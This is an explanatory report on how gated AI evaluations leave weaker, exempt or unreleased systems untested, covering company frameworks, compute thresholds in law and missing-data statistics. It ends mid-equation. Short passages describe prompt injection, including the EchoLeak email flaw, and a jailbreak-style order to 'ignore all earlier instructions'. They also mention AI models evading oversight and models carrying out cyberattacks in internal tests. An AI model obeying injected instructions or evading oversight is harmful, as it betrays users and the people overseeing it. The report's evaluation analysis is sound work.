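# Selection Bias and Missing Data in Gated AI Evaluations

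## What is a gated evaluation, and what does it leave unmeasured?

A gated evaluation tests AI systems in stages, with later tests covering only what passed an earlier one, called the gate. In this report, the gate usually measures capability (whether a system can do a task at all), and the later tests measure security or some other safety property. Gates are used in research, company safety policies and laws, largely because thorough safety testing is expensive. The drawback is that nobody learns how the systems that failed the gate would have done on the later tests.

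Suppose evaluators give 100 AI systems a capability test, and 40 pass. They then test the security of those 40, and 8 fail. They never test the security of the other 60.

| Capability gate | Security test | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 32 |
| Passed | Failed | 8 |
| Failed | Not run | 60 |

Suppose 40 of 100 systems pass the gate and are tested for security, and 8 of them fail. The evaluators can correctly report a 20% failure rate among the systems they tested. This is a conditional rate, meaning a rate among the cases that passed a gate. Extending it to all 100 systems assumes that the 60 untested systems resemble the 40 tested ones. It is also a mistake to conclude that only 8 of the 100 are insecure, since that assumes all 60 untested systems are secure. People rely on this second assumption whenever they reason that a system too weak to pass the gate is too weak to do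 any harm.

### What the tests measure

A useful running example is an airline's booking agent. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as buying a ticket, as well as answering questions. The example comes from *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), which presents MLCommons' scheme for grading agents. MLCommons is a consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

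Capability is the ability to do a task in ordinary circumstances, such as booking a flight to London Heathrow when a customer asks for one. A capability score is the share of such tasks that a system completes, or an index built from such shares. The same agent can pass one capability gate and fail another, depending on how each gate counts success. McGregor and colleagues, for example, looked at whether agents could pass four runs in a row on several tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass four in a row only about 41% of the time, if the runs are independent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents able to solve a task often fail to solve it consistently.

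Robustness is the ability to cope with unusual circumstances when nobody is attacking. Suppose the airline's card payments go down. A robust agent retries for a few minutes and then tells the customer that it can't finish the booking, while a fragile one keeps retrying until the card processor blocks the whole airline. An agent's capability is a poor guide to its robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) tested 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

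Security concerns how a system behaves when someone tries to exploit it. For example, a customer might tell a flight-booking agent to ignore all earlier instructions and sell every first-class ticket for $1, and a secure agent would refuse. McGregor and colleagues also count misuse as a security problem, such as when a customer has the agent book refundable flights every day and cancel each one just before the deadline. A user's attempt to talk a system out of its safety rules is called a jailbreak, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark for how well systems resist jailbreaks.

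The attacker can also be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, to make it act against its user. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant behave in unintended ways and expose sensitive data, without the user clicking anything.

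Evaluators usually summarize such tests with an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve a stated result. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 emails that contain hidden instructions. It starts to follow the instructions in 30 cases, and in 10 of those it sends data to the attacker. The attack success rate is 30% if evaluators count starting to follow the instructions and 10% if they count sending data, so readers can't interpret the rate without knowing which result was counted.

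### Why evaluators use gates

The obvious reason for a gate is that it reduces the work of testing. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft that is a proposal and not a standard, lists 55 security metrics for agents. Applying them to all 100 systems would mean producing 5,500 results, compared with 2,200 with the gate. Many of those results need human effort, since Qi and colleagues recommend combining automated attacks with attacks by skilled people, who can probe more deeply. Building the tests also takes work. McGregor and colleagues think that trust in agents would require benchmarks for thousands of different tasks, so they propose building the demanding ones only when an agent is getting close to the market.

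A better reason than cost for skipping some security tests is that they mean very little for a system that can't do the task. Suppose an attacker tells a booking agent to sell a first-class ticket for $1, but the agent can never complete a booking. No sale goes through, but the agent would have failed to sell the ticket at full price too. It would get a perfect score on a hundred such attacks, and because that score would be worthless as evidence of resistance, leaving the cell blank is more honest than reporting it.

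Buyers' needs are another reason for the gate. An airline won't deploy an agent that can't book flights, so it has no use for a report on how that agent handles attackers. McGregor and colleagues wrote their scheme largely for such buyers, and the argument works for them.

They add that agents typically can't reach any reasonable degree of security if they are not robust, can't keep data confidential or don't stay within their assigned tasks. They put the security test late partly because they expect agents without these properties to fail it. On this reasoning, being stuck on a low rung suggests that a system is insecure, not that it is harmless.

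A gated evaluation can help a buyer decide which agent to deploy, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents in use across a whole market an attacker could take over. People deploy agents that would fail a strict capability test, and they use them for tasks other than the one tested. Most of the evidence about market-wide risk would therefore have to come from the 60 systems without a security result.

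### Systems, outputs and runs

A gate can act on a whole system, on a single output or on a single run.

The gates in the maturity ladder apply to systems. An agent starts at "research grade", where research benchmarks suggest that it may be able to do the task. It must then show that it is capable, and after that that it is bounded, meaning it sticks to its assigned tasks. The next levels are confidentiality, user control and robustness, which evaluators may test in parallel. Security follows these, and a final level covers remaining properties, such as the agent's ability to explain its actions.

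MLCommons illustrates the ladder with made-up results for four agents that manage a small shop's stock. One of them, BodegaBot, scores 90% on capability. The other three score between 51% and 54% and go no further. All four are marked "not eligible" under "Secure", BodegaBot presumably because it scored only 23% on robustness. Clive-3.7, one of the four, is the general-purpose system from which the others derive. McGregor and colleagues take it through three fictional tasks (stock management, car sales and investment), and it falls short of "capable" in each, so its security is never tested.

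As of December 2025, McGregor and colleagues had not found any task on which agents definitively qualified for the capability level, though they expected this to change soon. The ladder therefore had no security results for any agent. Its designers build each test only after some agent qualifies for it, so a missing result can mean that the test doesn't exist yet.

Gates on systems need not measure capability. Qi and colleagues describe a release process in which an agent first replays known past incidents. Only an agent that repeats none of the serious ones should go on to a simulated environment, where testers attack it. It is then released to a small share of real users only if its attack success rate stays under a set limit. An agent that fails the replay has no attack success rate from the second stage.

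Suppose one model writes 50 programs that let users log in to a website, and 30 of them run. The evaluators check those 30 for security holes and skip the rest. This gate acts on outputs, so 20 of the programs have no security result even though the model passed every gate for systems.

Gates on runs are the easiest to miss because they often look like routine data cleaning. Suppose evaluators expose an agent to a prompt injection in 200 runs. The agent runs out of time in 30 and refuses to continue in 20, and the evaluators drop all 50. The attack succeeds in 15 of the remaining 150 runs, a rate of 10%. Over all 200 runs, the rate would be 7.5%. Both figures are correct, but refusing may be what a secure agent should do, and dropping the refusals makes the agent look worse. We don't know how the timed-out runs would have ended, and in some of them the attack may have been halfway to success.

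Readers often can't tell which choice the evaluators made. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure, including a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, static benchmarks. Ghaderi was the only scorer, and the average covers all five kinds of disclosure, so this is indirect evidence about dropped runs.

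### Unmeasured and undefined values

A blank in a table of results can mean either that a value exists but nobody measured it, or that there is no value to measure.

The missing values for the 60 systems that failed the capability gate mostly exist. An attacker could send any of these systems a poisoned email, and with more money the evaluators could find out what would happen. But no budget could produce a figure for how often attackers break into a program during use if the program never runs, because that rate is undefined when nobody is using it.

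A rough way to tell an undefined result from an unmeasured one is to ask whether more testing would fill the cell. The answer depends on what the cell describes. The broken program doesn't run, so its security in use is undefined. Flaws in its code are merely unmeasured, because a reviewer can read the source and find, for example, a password check that anyone could bypass. That flaw matters because it will go live if a programmer later repairs the one line that stopped the program from running. An evaluator who writes a dash in both cells loses this useful distinction.

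Some security questions about a system are still meaningful when it fails at one task. If a booking agent can't book, asking whether it resists an order to sell cheap tickets may have no meaningful answer. But if it can read the passenger list and send messages, an evaluation can still ask whether it would pass a customer's travel plans to a stranger.

The two kinds of blank need different treatment. Evaluators can measure an unmeasured value or try to estimate it. How well an estimate works depends on why the value is missing, and statisticians classify missing data by that reason. An undefined value can't be estimated, so evaluators have to ask a different question, such as what share of all 50 programs both run and are secure.

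Some published schemes handle missing results carefully. In MLCommons's illustration, one cell for BodegaBot is marked "pending" where others are marked "not eligible", so readers can distinguish a test that is still to come from one that the rules withhold. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded the engineering of 30 publicly available agents from their code and documentation. It gave 18 of them a level and reported the other 12 as undetermined, because the AI models acting as judges had not seen the files they needed. It did not treat a safeguard as absent when nobody had looked for it.

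### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed a selection. The standard illustration is a story about Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. American bombers came back from Europe with many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines. The military wanted to add armour where the holes were. Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there were the ones that hadn't come back.

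*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints eight wartime memoranda, which consist mostly of equations for the probability that a plane survives a given number of hits. The logic of the story appears in a worked example with hypothetical data. The engines make up about 25% of the area exposed to a certain type of cannon, but only 14% of the cannon hits on returning planes are in the engines. The shortfall points to planes that were hit in the engines and went down. In this example, Wald calculates that a cannon hit on the engine destroys the plane about 53% of the time, far more often than a cannon hit anywhere else.

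The memoranda include the remark that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor", but no order to armour the engines. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked the popular version against the documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. In a postscript, he added a later recollection by W. Allen Wallis, who chronicled the group's work, that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits. So there probably was a disagreement, though perhaps not the dramatic scene in the popular version.

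In a less famous passage that matters more for AI testing, Wald points out that returning planes alone can't show both where hits land and how deadly they are. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal. The data would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Wald needed information from outside the sample, such as the spread of the enemy's guns or a trial with dummy bullets.

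The 60 untested systems resemble Wald's missing planes only in part. His planes were missing because hits had destroyed them, so the selection depended directly on what he wanted to measure. The 60 systems dropped out because of low capability scores, and whether those scores are related to security is still an open question. Wald knew that every missing plane was lost, while the evaluators don't know how any of the 60 systems would have performed. He couldn't inspect planes that had crashed in enemy territory, but the evaluators still have all 60 systems and could pay to test some of them.

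## Which systems do current policies and laws leave untested?

Most of the gates in force at the end of 2026 apply to AI models, the trained systems from which developers build agents and chatbots. Companies sort models by whether they could give serious help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, while lawmakers mostly sort them by how much computing went into training. Models below these thresholds are exempt from the heavier tests. Release is also a gate, because outside testers mostly see only the models that companies have released and so miss some of the strongest ones.

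### Google's capability levels

Google DeepMind's policy is an example of a gated evaluation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 since April, is based on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Other levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI research. Unlike in the airline example, passing this gate is a bad result, because it means the model is dangerous enough to need more work.

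None of the levels is numerical, so Google's staff run tests called early warning evaluations and then judge how close the model is, with outside experts where needed. They also set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. If a model crosses an alert threshold but staff think it is still far from the critical level, they may reset the threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it lets the people running the gate change the threshold after seeing the result.

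Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google develops safeguards such as monitoring and jailbreak detection, and tests how easily an attacker could get around them. It writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body has to agree before the model goes to outside users. Google also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft.

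A model below all the levels needs none of this. The framework treats its risk as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried or someone misused it. Google's other safety practices still apply, so the model may well go through other tests, but the framework doesn't call for testing how well the model's safeguards hold.

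Version 3.1 lowers the threshold in some areas by adding Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Reaching it triggers periodic assessments of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. These may cover what the model tends to do as well as what it is able to do. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked levels yet, so the only threshold in those areas is still severe harm.

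All of this depends on an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, which is also gated. Google does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, which it defines as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models. For later versions, staff check indicators such as size and general benchmark scores, and repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. They "may" make the same check on models behind the frontier. Google can also skip the assessment for a small private release if its governance body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a capability level.

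Suppose Google produces 20 models and versions in a year. Staff decide that 8 need a full assessment, and 3 of those reach a capability level that triggers safeguard testing. Then 3 models have results on how well their safeguards work, 5 have results on dangerous capabilities only, and 12 have neither. Good safeguard results for the 3 would not tell a reader anything about the safeguards on the other 17.

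### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, similarly sets High and Critical capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and an internal advisory group can then request slower, deeper studies. The framework requires no safeguards for a model that reaches neither level.

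Anthropic started with the same design but has moved away from it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original 2023 policy, which paired capability levels with required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, centres on Risk Reports, with rules for what they contain, when they appear and how outsiders review them. The old safety levels are now in an appendix.

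One of the remaining capability thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Together they show a weakness of testing one model at a time, since a company can cross a threshold that none of its released models has crossed.

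### Developers behind the frontier

Smaller developers have their own template. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for companies whose models are well behind the best. A model counts as pre-frontier if it passes three checks:

- It scores below a General Capability Threshold on every listed benchmark of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
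- It scores below Pre-Hazard Thresholds on every listed benchmark related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

A developer whose models meet all these conditions can treat them as safe to build and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk. If a model fails any condition, the developer must run the full evaluation and show that the model can't do certain dangerous tasks even after a serious effort to make it succeed, including further training and better tools. The developer must also adopt protections that match any dangerous abilities it can't rule out.

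This is a better gate than one based on general ability alone. Even the weakest model gets some quick tests of dangerous knowledge, such as multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols. METR lists reference scores on these tests of 79% for human experts and about 57% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and leaves each developer to set a cut-off well below those scores. Models below the cut-off still do not get the more demanding tests, which measure how well a model performs when testers try hard to draw out its abilities and how well its safeguards withstand attack.

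It is hard to decide where to set the threshold for full evaluation as the field advances. METR suggests the frontier of early 2024 as an example. A developer that kept that threshold today would have to fully evaluate a large share of its new models, including cheap ones. Raising the threshold with the frontier would keep costs down, but being behind the frontier would no longer be much evidence that a model is safe, because a model well behind the best of 2026 can do things that no model could do in early 2024.

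### Training compute

Laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would take about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations,

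before counting any later stages of training.

That would put it over the line in the European Union, where the AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of models below the line have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy, but the European Commission can also designate one of these models as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above the line.

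The same model would also fall below California's threshold. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Any developer that trains one must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so it mainly requires disclosure. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law for frontier developers.

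In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, taking fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that Kaplan's statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer under California law, then, even though most of the models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under that law.

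This matters because some duties follow the model and others follow the company. Take a Claude-like model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Does it cover this model? |
|---|---|
| California: report when releasing the model | No |
| California: report critical safety incidents | No, since the law defines these by reference to frontier models |
| California: publish a safety framework | Only if the developer is large and has another model above 10^26, and the framework need not cover this one |
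| California: protect whistleblowers | Applies to the employer if it has another model above 10^26 |
| EU: testing, risk assessment and incident reports | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| US federal hacking tests | Compute plays no part |
| Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability levels | Being under 10^26 exempts nothing |

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see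 their figures.

If he is right about efficiency, a compute gate is most lenient on developers who get the most ability from a given amount of computing. The models below the threshold are then a mixture of weak ones and efficient ones, and a regulator can't tell them apart by compute alone. The problem grows as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore help only for a while. METR's template partly avoids this by calling for a fresh evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the "effective" compute of the last one evaluated, a measure that gives credit for better methods. SB 53 has a slower remedy, a yearly review of its definitions by the state's Department of Technology.

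Pretraining loss might be a better measurement to use. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each company commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Two models with the same loss could differ a lot in how well they hack, and a gate based only on loss would treat them alike.

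### The US hacking tests

The federal government's scheme measures hacking ability directly. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, officials develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to have the government determine whether their model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The order prohibits using these provisions to create any mandatory licensing or approval.

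For its purpose, this is a more sensible gate than compute, because it depends on how good a model is at breaking into computers, whatever the model's size. But it measures only hacking, so it would give no reason to look further at a model that is middling at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

The rest of the scheme is hard to assess because it is secret. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished the framework, but it hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project then produced 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration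 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made in September. The executive order is therefore the closest thing the public has to an official text, and it doesn't specify what the government does with a model during those 30 days.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the scheme will exempt cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download, whatever their abilities. The exemption is strange because Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's weights may allow people to strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Open models are the easiest kind for independent researchers to test after release, so tests may still happen, but they may come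 too late. In the EU, by contrast, open models are exempt from some of the lighter duties but lose that exemption once they count as posing systemic risk.

An outsider who finds no federal result for a model can't tell whether the developer never volunteered it, it scored below the threshold, or it was exempt. A low score on good hacking tests would offer at least some reassurance, but a developer's decision not to take part wouldn't. If careful companies are also more willing to volunteer, the models the government tests will be safer than the ones it doesn't.

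### The case for thresholds

Testing every system to close these gaps would be a mistake, because good safety tests are slow and few people can run them. In one of METR's example tests for weapons risk, people without technical expertise attempt safe tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. Some have the model's help and others don't. A large company can afford to recruit the participants and pay experts to design the tasks. A ten-person company that adapts an existing model to summarize insurance claims could spend more on the study than on the product.

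Testers' time is limited too. Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year, 20 of them are dangerous, and the available experts can examine 20 models properly. If they choose at random, they will examine 0.4 of the dangerous models on average. If a gate puts half of the dangerous models into their queue, they will examine 10. So even a crude gate is much better than none, as long as danger is concentrated above it. A gate helps less when many of the dangerous models fall below it, because the experts never see those models.

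Compute also has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas a hacking test requires a model that already exists. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations knows that California's rules will apply, and a startup planning one of 10^23 knows that they won't. That certainty is very useful to small companies, but the secret federal threshold doesn't provide it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework, while the preview largely left out open-source developers. Small developers might be exempt, but they have less chance than their largest competitors to find out.

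These arguments support spending most of the testing budget on the models above the line, but they don't justify leaving the other models untested or describing them as safe.

### Unreleased models

Some models go untested because they fall below a threshold. Outside testers also lack results for many of the most capable models, because companies haven't released them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's most recent measurements of how well models do work relevant to AI research. These measurements rest on evaluations of public models, since outsiders can't test a model without access to it.

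The best models are not public. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI has also plotted an unreleased model of its own.

The missing results may not be a random sample. A company can keep a model back for reasons that may have little to do with safety, such as cost or unfinished training. But if it keeps a model back because the model behaved badly in tests, outsiders will have no results for it, and an average over released models will make the industry's models look safer than they are. That case would be closer to Wald's missing planes than the 60 weak systems were, because the selection depends on what the tests would have measured.

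Outsiders have reason to test unreleased models too. Employees use these models, and the models take actions that can cause harm. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Model 2, an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in August to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic had also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three models carried out during internal tests.

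Some of the current rules reach models in internal use, though unevenly:

- Google requires its misuse safeguards only for outside releases. For models that reach its levels for AI research or for stealth, it also reviews high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure.
- California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. A model under 10^26 operations escapes this as well.
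- The EU's duties attach mainly to models on the market. A recital of the AI Act leaves out a provider's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.
- The federal scheme can cover models under development, but its 30 days of access count back from a planned release to trusted partners. A model that a company intends to keep to itself has no such date.

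Results for these models often exist, but only inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 and describes a review conducted before internal deployment. This is much better than publishing nothing, but the company is reporting on itself. Outsiders can test a weak public model if they can fund the work, as the evaluators in the earlier example could with their 60 systems, but they can't test Model 2 unless Anthropic gives them access.

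In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already had a version of this access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

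## What can results from the systems that passed say about those that did not?

Of the 100 systems in the earlier example, 40 passed the capability gate, and 8 of those 40 failed the security test. How much we can infer from this about the other 60 depends on why they have no security results. Statisticians have studied missing data for decades, because people skip survey questions and patients drop out of trials, and most of their findings apply to AI evaluations with little change.

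### Rubin's three categories

The usual classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Applying it to gated evaluations requires three symbols. C is a system's capability score. Y is 1 if the system would fail the security test and 0 if it would pass, whether or not anyone runs the test. T is 1 if evaluators run the test and 0 if they don't.

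Security results are missing completely at random if every system has the same chance of a test:

P(T = 1 | C, Y) = P(T = 1)

The bar means "given", so the equation means that knowing a system's capability and security doesn't help predict whether evaluators tested it. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a study of how to shorten benchmarks, comes close to meeting this condition. It covers 18 models and about 1.1 million individual scores, of which 4.29% are missing, mainly because some saved versions of the models were unavailable. Even these gaps may not be completely random, since a company that withdraws models will probably start with the old ones.

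Results are missing at random if the chance of a test depends only on things that were recorded, such as the capability score:

P(T = 1 | C, Y) = P(T = 1 | C)

The name is misleading because a gate can follow a strict rule and still satisfy this equation. If an airline records every booking agent's score and tests the security of those that score at least 60%, then when two agents have the same score, it tests both or neither, however secure they are.

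Results are missing not at random if a system's chance of being tested still depends on Y among systems with the same C. One example is a company that runs a jailbreak test on all its models and publishes only the good results. For readers, T is then 1 when a result is public, and the other results are missing because they are bad.

These terms are not fully settled. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's paper, and that later writers have used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition applies only to the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

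The difference matters if a company plans to hide any bad result, tests ten models, gets ten good results and publishes them all. This satisfies Rubin's definition because nothing is missing, but it fails the stricter one because the company would have hidden a bad result. Seaman and colleagues describe a published disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a similar case. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a company's reporting, and Mealli and Rubin (2015) named it "missing always at random" in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*. The airline's gate satisfies both definitions.

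### Why a recorded score isn't enough

Rubin proved that when data are missing at random, analysts using certain methods can ignore the process that made them missing, provided that the process shares no parameters with what they are estimating. Seaman and colleagues worry that readers will take this as permission to ignore the missing data as well. A reader who made that mistake might conclude that a gate based on a published score does no harm.

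The problem shows up in the formula that the assumption makes available. The economist Charles Manski sets it out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). In the notation used here it is

P(Y = 1) = sum over every score c of P(Y = 1 | C = c, T = 1) × P(C = c)

In words, take the insecure share among the tested systems at each capability score, and weight it by how common that score is among all systems. This works well if evaluators test some systems at every score. But a gate leaves no tested systems at any score below the cut, so the formula calls for the insecure share of an empty group. The condition that fails is overlap, which requires every kind of system to have some chance of a test:

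P(T = 1 | C = c) > 0 for every score c that occurs

To see how much this matters, suppose the 100 systems are spread evenly over five score bands and the pass mark is 60%.

| Capability score | Systems | Tested | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 60–79% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 40–59% | 20 | 0 | Unknown |
| 20–39% | 20 | 0 | Unknown |
| 0–19% | 20 | 0 | Unknown |

The insecure share rises from 15% in the top band to 25% in the next one. One analyst extends that trend to the three bands below the pass mark and gets 35%, 45% and 55%, which adds 27 insecure systems for a total of 35. Another analyst thinks that systems below the pass mark are mostly too clumsy to carry out an attacker's instructions, and puts their insecure share at 5%, which adds 3 for a total of 11. The first estimate is more than three times the second, although both analysts accept that the data are missing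 at random and both fit the tested systems perfectly.

Any claim about the lower three bands is therefore extrapolation. It may be sound if someone understands why weak agents fail and can argue from that. But the security results alone can't support it, and testing the top 40 more carefully wouldn't change that. Testing even a few randomly chosen low scorers would help more, because it would restore overlap. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, when only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one.

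### When readers know less than the evaluators

Whether data are missing at random depends on what was recorded, and readers often have less of the record than evaluators do. Suppose the straight-line analyst is right that 35 of the 100 systems are insecure. In that case, the evaluators tested 8 of the 35 insecure systems (23%) and 32 of the 65 secure ones (49%). Anyone with the capability scores can explain the difference, because the evaluators tested either every system in a capability band or none of them. But a reader who sees only the 40 security results has no way to account for secure systems being about twice as likely to be tested, so for that reader the data are missing not at random.

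Unrecorded exceptions do similar damage, including to the evaluators' own analysis. An engineer might notice a low-scoring agent leaking passwords and request a security test despite its score. If this happens several times, the low scorers that get tested will be unusually bad, and an analyst who treats them as typical will underestimate the rest. Exceptions can also make untested systems look better than they are, if developers who expect good results persuade evaluators to test their low-scoring systems. For the public, the US hacking tests described earlier have both problems, because the threshold is secret and developers volunteer.

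Some real gaps are hard to classify. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes two from the summer of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. This reason has no obvious connection to how well the model reasons. Outsiders also had no scores for Claude Mythos 5, which was unreleased. It lacked Fable 5's extra safeguards, so its results were missing partly because of what it could do.

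### The widest possible range

Manski's own approach is to ask what the data show before anyone assumes anything about the missing part. The insecure share of all 100 systems is a weighted average of the share among the tested and the share among the untested:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) + P(Y = 1 | T = 0) × P(T = 0)

The evaluators know three of these four numbers. The tested share is 0.4, the untested share is 0.6, and 20% of the tested systems are insecure. Call the unknown insecure share among the untested q. Then

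P(Y = 1) = 0.2 × 0.4 + q × 0.6 = 0.08 + 0.6q

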